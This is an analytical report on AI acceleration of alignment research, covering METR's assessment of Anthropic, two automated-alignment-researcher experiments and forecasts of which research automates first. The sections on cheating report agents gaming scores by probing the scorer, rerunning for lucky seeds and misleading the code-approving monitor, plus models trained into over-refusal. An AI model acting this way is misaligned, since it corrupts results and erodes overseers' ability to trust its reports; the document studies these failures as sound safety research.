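Scientists also use AI unevenly across the stages of a project. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude in various fields. Writing and communication made up 32% of the sessions but only 16% of researchers' working time. Developing ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of sessions and 7.1% of working time, and collecting data made up 11.5% of sessions and 28.6% of working time. These figures don't measure how much time each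 session saved, and alignment researchers can often collect data by running code. Still, speeding up writing and communication can save at most 16% of working time.

Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. Under its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it estimated that AI had sped up progress by at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards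 Potential RSI in 2027*. Its estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

The most thorough outside check came in November. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Employees told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants.

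According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But that period already included some help from AI, so comparing with it may understate the gain over having no AI. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it leaves out the less clearly defined work on which the safety researcher lost most of their expected speedup.

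Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

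If progress really has doubled, the researchers themselves must have gained much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. **From all progress to software.** If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for progress to double. If they used to supply half of all progress, for example, they must now improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
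2. **From software to labour.** If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that it may now be about 10 times.

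She means a serial speedup, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any number of hires. She notes that 10x is close to the 12x that staff reported. But her figure depends heavily on the square root in the second step. With the exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, a 2.5x software speedup would require labour to be 4 to 21 times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

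The result depends just as much on the starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms used to supply half of that progress, her first two steps give a labour gain of about 3 times. That is still well above Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times from earlier in 2026. He had expected progress itself to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's finding surprised some of those who follow the question most closely.

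## How well have AI agents done on alignment problems by themselves?

Staff surveys and benchmark trends measure how much AI helps people who still do the research themselves. Anthropic has also run two experiments in which AI did most of the work. In each, a team of Claude agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, received an alignment problem and a way to score solutions, then proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods without help. The agents outscored human researchers both times, but the scores are a poor measure of how much faster the research went.

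### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the answers of a less capable one. This stands in for the problem people may face later of training AI that knows more than they do. The less capable model gets some answers wrong, and the more capable one should learn the task without learning the mistakes.

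Researchers score such methods by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Here "ceiling" is the accuracy the strong student model would reach if it trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of 0, so a good method has to stop the student from imitating the teacher too closely.

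The experiment used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem, each in its own workspace, with a shared forum for findings and a shared store of code. They could not see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

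After five days and about 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Some of the agents' methods were fairly intuitive. One estimated how likely each of the teacher's answers was to be wrong, corrected the answers accordingly and trained the student on the result, reaching a PGR of 0.78. One of the stranger methods kept only the half of the training examples whose answers best fitted the student's internal representation of the text, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues could still follow the methods, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

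The agents did best when each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A team of nine without such suggestions soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow also hurt performance, because it pushed the agents into full training runs before they had tested doubtful assumptions in small experiments.

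### Cheating and transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher.
- On coding tasks, agents ran the code against tests and read off whether it worked. They also grouped the solutions by which AI model had probably written them, and learned which groups tended to be right.
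- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.
- Agents trained the same model with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and kept the luckiest result.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, about ten in hundreds of hours.

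Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But an agent that can check its score without limit can also fit its method to the test questions by honest trial and error, so the best method's score of 0.97 probably overstates how good it is.

As a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the methods to new data from maths and coding tasks, changing only settings such as the learning rate. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

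They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains had vanished in production, and Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective. But the technical post identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If the technical post is right, the trial did not test the best method.

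Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the base model, whose preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspected they had elicited those preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The failure fits with the coding results, where a method that depended on a particular strength of one model stopped working when that strength was missing, but a single failed trial doesn't show that agents' methods can't work at scale.

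### Fixing ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next experiment was closer to the work of preparing a model for release. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), power seeking and privacy violations. Anthropic had introduced a similar agent, A3, in March.

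For each failure, the process had five steps:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Each of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from the agent or a stronger model.
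4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

Steps 2 to 5 repeated for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

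$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ shares together and takes the $n$th root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so agents could not win by fixing only the easiest one.

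The number of benchmarks used for scoring mattered a lot. When the researchers scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark (which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and -11.9% of the gap, so it made performance worse on the second.

According to Anthropic, the agents found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers then checked whether the methods had changed the models' behaviour more generally.

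The researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some of these tests were harder than others. The deception test used a different dataset, but the power-seeking test used unseen games from the same collection the agents had worked on. The gains also held when the researchers applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

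Finally, they used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model over one or more turns. An AI judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models did better on almost every type of failure and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, so the model was still far from honest.

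In the audit, a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues checked only these two failures, with four methods for each, so they could not tell whether the benefit levels off. If it does, much of the agents' later work improved the benchmark score without making the models noticeably safer.

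The results on general ability are less reassuring than the headline claims. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following. But its tests were small, and a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points before it counted. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the tests were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The tests were not fully independent, because some shared the same untrained model, but the pattern still suggests that the methods impaired instruction-following.

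The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that the winning methods preserve general capability. The paper version says they "largely" preserve it, drops "reliably" from the title and adds "well-characterized". The paper's wording describes what the agents did more fairly.

In a larger test, twelve agents spent a week on each of two models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and tried to improve ten safety measures at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. Improving one measure rarely made another much worse. The main side effect was that models became less willing to help with harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. A method that made the model refuse too much scored 48, so without a check on refusals,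 the agents would have appeared to do more than twice as well.

### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, who had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits could spend up to eight hours on each idea for a training method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

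The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But people could not test and revise their ideas, even when an idea scored zero because it slightly worsened one benchmark while improving two others. On three failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the human ideas were easy to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

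The agents' scores are also biased upwards, because each is the best of about 150 noisy results. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would score about 8 points too high. People submitted only about four ideas per failure, so their scores gained much less from luck. This bias casts more doubt on the size of the agents' lead than on whether their methods work, which the hidden benchmarks and audits check separately.

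One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' lead on deception look especially large because it compares the average of the agents' best results over several runs (85% of the gap closed) with the average of all the human ideas (20%). Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea somewhere between about 60% and 70%. Both winning ideas were based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as in a neutral setting.

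The researchers also tested whether people could help by choosing where the agents should start. The 30 runs given a human idea to develop got about the same results as the 30 that chose their own direction. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared after about 20 methods.

This result seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where different starting suggestions helped a lot. One possible reason is that the August agents all began with a literature survey, which already gave them many starting points. The weak-to-strong result also compared only one team with another, so it may be partly due to chance. The null result doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because the survey is full of them. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique,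 in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The agents could produce less conventional ideas when they had to. The researchers reran two of the searches with an AI judge that blocked any proposal it found too predictable. The new winning methods were more novel by the judge's measure and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the new power-seeking method did much better than the old one, but the new sycophancy method did worse.

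### Cheating in the August study

The August agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than the weak-to-strong team. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden test data. After the runs, AI monitors read the record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

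The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, made the final judgement on each flagged case. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or hide unfavourable runs.

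### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The plan to hand over alignment research depends on one generation of AI helping to align the next. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than the early Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method.

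In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

Anthropic described the dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. That figure compares numbers of training examples and doesn't measure how much research time the agent saved. The comparison with the released model also favours Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5 chose its data by repeatedly running the audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many behaviours outside the ten, including some that nobody has a test for. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. This is a serious gap because developers often train models extensively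 on such tasks.

### How fast were the agents?

The agents' PGR of 0.97 was about four times the human score of 0.23, but nobody measured how long people would need to reach 0.97, so this doesn't show that the agents worked four times as fast. The two human researchers stopped after a week, and they tuned existing methods rather than looking for new ones. The ratio is also limited because PGR has a maximum of 1. If people had reached 0.6, no agent could have scored more than 1.7 times as high, however quickly it worked.

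Cost gives a slightly better comparison. People in the August study earned $150 an hour. At that rate, the two weak-to-strong researchers would have earned $16,800 for seven eight-hour days, about as much as the $18,000 spent on the agents. The agents got a much better result on this problem for similar money, although the human figure leaves out computing costs and the agents had the human methods to start from.

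The August agents cost only about $4 an hour each in model use, which leaves out the cost of the chips that trained and tested the models. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five, the agents took 32 agent-hours and about $130 in model use to beat the best human idea. One human idea cost up to $1,200. The times are closer, at 6.4 hours for the agents and up to eight for the people, but the people only thought and wrote, while the agents also ran experiments.

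Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Neither experiment tested this, and the August study gives some reasons to doubt it. Each of the five agents completed about 30 rounds in up to 48 hours, or roughly one every hour and a half, and most of that time probably went on training and testing. Adding agents allows more rounds to run in parallel but doesn't shorten each round. On average, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

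The experiments also leave out work that people did beforehand. For the August study, people chose the failures, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark, wrote the rules and built the monitors. For the weak-to-strong experiment, they put substantial effort into removing shortcuts from the data, then had to deal with the ones the agents found. Neither team reported how long this took. If the preparation takes three weeks and people would need another nine to search for a method, agents that finish the search in two days would make the whole project about 3.5 times faster. By Amdahl's law, faster agents could raise that only to 4. Some of the preparation is reusable, though, so the speedup would be larger on later projects that use the same benchmarks. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, which should help other teams reuse this work.

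Agents can probably take over most of the search for a method on problems like these, and do it cheaply. Anthropic argued that running many cheap experiments might make up for weak "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas are worth trying. But on both problems, an agent could find out within an hour or two whether an idea had worked, and problems with good measures of success are easier to automate.

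### Problems without a score

There is much less evidence about agents working on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

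Two papers are a small sample, and the people judging the results had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them stricter. But these agents used the same model as the ones that did well in Anthropic's August study, so the type of problem probably explains much of the difference. An agent with a leaderboard can drop an idea when its score is low, while an agent without one has to decide what evidence would answer the question and notice when its approach has failed.

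Even when a problem comes with a score, the score may measure the wrong thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an online discussion, includes the objection that the scores agents optimise often don't capture what an alignment task is meant to achieve. In the single-benchmark test on prompt injection, for example, the agents closed most of the measured gap, but the model was no safer against other attacks. The researchers could see this only because they had other benchmarks for comparison.

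## Which parts of alignment work would speed up most, and would capabilities research gain more?

The agents struggle with problems that have no score, which suggests that AI will speed up some parts of alignment research much more than others. Several researchers have tried to predict which parts AI will take over first, and they use similar criteria.

### What makes research easier to automate

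Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a measurable target. Some alignment work is like this, such as lowering the rate at which a model flatters users, cheats on tasks or misreports its own reasoning. In "normal science", researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was worth running, what its results mean and what to try next. Experts in physics and biology still agree on many of these questions, which Carlsmith attributes to empirical tests and mathematics that others can check. He puts much of alignment research in this group. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and no later test shows who was right. Examples from alignment include working out how an AI could escape human control, defining agency more clearly, and criticising plans that nobody can test yet.

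Research can move between these groups. For example, people could only theorise about AI that fakes good behaviour until models became capable enough for experiments. One objection to the split is that normal science also depends on conceptual work. Experimenters may not be measuring what they think they are, and finding such mistakes takes conceptual thinking.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, instead divides the work into "pipeline automation", where AI carries out a procedure that people have already designed, and "research automation", where AI also comes up with the ideas. Hobbhahn thinks AI can take on work sooner when the task has a clear structure, a clear objective and good feedback, so he expects it to run many safety pipelines well before it can do original research.

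David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gives the most detailed criteria in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a task: how easily people can check the output, how well they have specified the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. He uses them to sort research into four categories, from easiest to hardest to automate: carrying out a specified experiment, doing open-ended technical work within one field, turning a vague worry into a precise question, and deciding which directions are worth pursuing.

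Carlsmith, Hobbhahn and Africa all agree that AI will take over a task sooner if people can tell whether the result is good, and they roughly agree on which work is easiest and hardest to judge. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be, since Hobbhahn thanks Carlsmith for discussions and Africa draws on Carlsmith's views. They differ on how much the hard-to-judge work matters. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing far more of today's empirical work. Africa thinks that most of his team's research agendas are stuck on formalisation, his word for making a vague worry precise. Three of the five agendas explicitly state that the right precise questions are still missing. If Africa is right, faster experiments will help much less than Carlsmith hopes.

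### Coding and running experiments

Africa expected AI to do nearly all specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. This includes writing code from a description, running a standard set of tests on a new model, and proving a lemma when the strategy is clear.

The best evidence that agents can do research engineering unaided comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents did all the engineering but wrote papers that the original authors rejected. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and chips for experiments. One research question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, which bears on alignment. The other was about detecting when a model's input data has shifted from its training data.

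The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

Bowkis and colleagues point out, though, that even tasks that appear well defined involve many judgement calls about details, and that these affect whether an experiment is valid. In Kirgis's study, the agents ran their experiments competently but tested ideas on small, artificial datasets, which the human graders considered one of the worst flaws. AI could therefore write all the code for an experiment and still leave a person with a good deal of work.

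Open-ended technical work has moved more slowly. Africa gives the example of research at Google DeepMind on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can spot mistakes. Strong teams with access to automation still ran into problems that were hard to anticipate, such as juries whose members were too correlated.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and data

Hobbhahn expects AI to help a lot with building evaluations. Anthropic showed in 2022 that language models could write large sets of simple test questions about a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that agents could next build complex scenarios in which the tested model has to act, and could eventually maintain a million of them around the clock, while people decide which dangers to test for. This seems to him a narrower skill than AI research in general, so specialised agents might be good at it one model generation earlier.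 A weaker model can also write tests of how a stronger model tends to behave, although tests of what the stronger model can do are harder for it to write.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much direction agents need for this kind of work. They asked Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, to build benchmarks for AI research agents. It wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, using criticism from an AI judge and the results of attempts by itself and other models. Lower scores meant a harder benchmark.

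Without human direction, the model built a benchmark on which it scored 90 out of 100. Given a one-sentence brief from a person, it built a second benchmark, about whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve a criticism, and scored 84.4. Given a detailed specification and a selected set of source material, it built a third and scored 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, scored 98, 83.1 and 65.9 on the three. Detailed direction had a much smaller effect on another topic, avoiding research ideas that have already failed, where it lowered Opus 5's score from 90.7 to 84.4.

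These comparisons don't isolate the value of a person's ideas, because the undirected agent chose its own topic and ran only once, and the detailed brief came with better source material. A third test gives cleaner evidence. The agent was building tasks about bugs that quietly spoil a training run, and after five rounds its benchmark was still too easy. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. In one half, a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as using complete files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with the instructions and only to 88.1 without them. A few sentences from an expert made a large difference, at least in this one run.

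Most alignment evaluations mainly need to measure the right behaviour, rather than be difficult. But Li and colleagues found problems with this too. Some of the benchmarks leaked their answers to the models being tested, and the AI judge caught defects like this that the scores couldn't reveal.

Red-teaming has a clearer objective, because an attack either produces the bad behaviour or doesn't. Hobbhahn imagines thousands of agents attacking a model in parallel, with people at first designing the general methods. He expects AI to take longer to invent new kinds of attack. He also expects early gains in monitoring, where one AI watches another for misbehaviour. Researchers can improve a monitor by trying many small changes to its instructions or training, most of which don't need much insight. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of varied, realistic situations for testing monitors.

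Current monitors miss many cheats. Li and colleagues also gave models 169 records of research agents that had cheated and asked them to find the commands responsible. The median record had 264 commands, of which one was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. In most records, the researchers had used AI to insert the cheating.

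Data generation is probably among the parts that would speed up most, because a large number of examples can make up for lower quality. A researcher studying how to catch sabotage can use thousands of examples of an AI planting a flaw in code, even if few would fool an expert. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for a stronger model also suggests that AI can do this work usefully. Realism is still a limit, since examples that look artificial may teach a model to behave well only in artificial situations.

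### Interpretability

Much interpretability work is repetitive once someone has worked out what to look for. Hobbhahn's examples include labelling the features inside a network (patterns of activity that seem to stand for a concept), checking whether the labels are accurate, and linking features into circuits that carry out a computation. AI could do all of these at a scale people can't match. Africa considers working out what a feature or circuit really represents a harder, open-ended problem. A plausible label is easy to produce and may be wrong, so the gain depends on how reliable the checks are.

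In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher wrote that how far AI can automate research depends mostly on how conceptual the research is. They considered their own work more conceptual than most safety research, so they expected larger average gains elsewhere. They later halved their estimate for their own work, so the expected gain for the rest of the field may need to come down too.

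Automating the empirical parts of alignment could make the conceptual parts easier to automate later. Carlsmith argues that large amounts of interpretability research would help people decide when to trust AI on questions where they can't check the answers themselves. AI could also run many experiments on methods for checking AI's work.

### Theory and concepts

Theory contains two kinds of work with very different prospects. The first is proving well-defined statements, which gives results that others can check. In March, Africa guessed that AI would take over this work 6 to 12 months later than experimental work. At the time, the best models solved about half the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and scored about the same on a difficult coding benchmark, so he concluded that well-defined theory was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering.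 That evidence is out of date, because in September QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier. A lag in mathematics is now a weaker reason to expect little from AI in theory, although research problems are rarely stated as neatly as benchmark questions.

Deciding what to prove is harder. To test for "deceptive alignment", where a model behaves well in training only to protect other goals, researchers need a definition precise enough that the test measures the right thing. They also have to choose among mathematical descriptions that may each capture part of the problem. Africa finds AI useful for suggesting 20 possible definitions for a person to compare. He guesses that this doubles the speed of the work, and in March he expected no big jump within 18 months. He described the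 quantitative evidence as thin.

This is much lower than the 5 to 10 times estimated for theory in the 2023 online discussion. Both figures could be right if theorists spend most of their time on proofs, because a large speedup on proofs could outweigh slow progress on definitions. If they spend most of their time choosing definitions, Africa's figure is closer to the overall gain.

Carlsmith sees some reasons for hope about conceptual work. He already finds models helpful on philosophical questions, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. But people have often disagreed about which conceptual work is good, so they may struggle to train an AI to do it better and may not recognise a good answer when they get one.

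### Choosing what to study

Africa expects that deciding which research matters will be the last part AI takes over, because it draws on technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues show how agents handle a smaller version of this problem, in which people have chosen the question but the agent decides how to answer it.

The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the agents' starting ideas, which resembled their own early ones, but the agents did poorly once an idea failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no approach of that kind could work, which one grader called a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their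 budget for model use unspent.

More feedback didn't solve this. The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims and never started again with a new approach. A person might therefore add a lot by reading the reviews and deciding when to start again, which would take far less time than doing the research.

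Two of Hobbhahn's milestones also seem not to have been reached together. He expected that AI able to work on research for more than eight hours, even on loosely defined projects, would have fairly useful ideas. These agents worked for days and had reasonable first ideas, but used the time badly.

The study calls for caution for reasons beyond its small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and one grader, Africa, had forecast a few months earlier that judgement would be hard to automate. The researchers who led the study also disclosed that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that model used its whole budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better. The collaborators surveyed beforehand had put the chance of at least a weak acceptance at 30%, so the result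 was not very surprising.

### What unequal gains add up to

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the overall effect. Suppose that an alignment researcher spends 30% of their time on coding, 30% on running experiments, 20% on evaluation and 20% on conceptual work. Suppose too that AI makes coding 10 times faster, experiments 2 times faster and evaluation 3 times faster, and doesn't help with conceptual work. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements. The overall speedup is

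$$S = \frac{1}{\frac{0.3}{10} + \frac{0.3}{2} + \frac{0.2}{3} + \frac{0.2}{1}} = \frac{1}{0.447} \approx 2.2.$$

A 40-hour week of work now takes about 18 hours. Conceptual work still takes 8 of those hours, so its share has grown from a fifth to almost half. Even instant coding would raise the overall speedup only to 2.4 times. Making conceptual work 5 times faster would raise it to 3.5 times, and applying Africa's guess of 2 times for formalisation to all the conceptual work would raise it to 2.9 times.

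The same reasoning suggests that some researchers will gain much more than others. A researcher who spends most of the week building evaluations could easily get several times as much done, while one who mainly develops definitions might notice little change. The formula also ignores how the parts depend on each other. If poor conceptual work leads a team to choose the wrong question, running the experiments twice as fast won't make the answer helpful.

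### Would capabilities research gain more?

Forethought's estimate that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster covers AI research as a whole. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which of ten areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, would first make progress ten times faster than with current tools.

The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score meant AI would speed the area up more easily. The largest weights, 2.5 each, went to clear feedback and to depending more on labour than on computing power. The other factors were reliance on engineering over insight (1.5), short tasks (1.0), companies' incentives to automate the area (0.5), a low risk of sabotage by scheming AI, which secretly pursues its own goals (0.4), and available training data (0.2). The scores combine the forecaster's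 judgements with ratings from three chatbots. The table shows the two heaviest factors and the weighted average of all seven.

| Area | Field | Clear feedback | Labour matters more than computing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running models efficiently | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
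| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training (further training after the main run) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (limiting harm from a model that may be hostile) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better algorithms for the main training run | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
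| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people check AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

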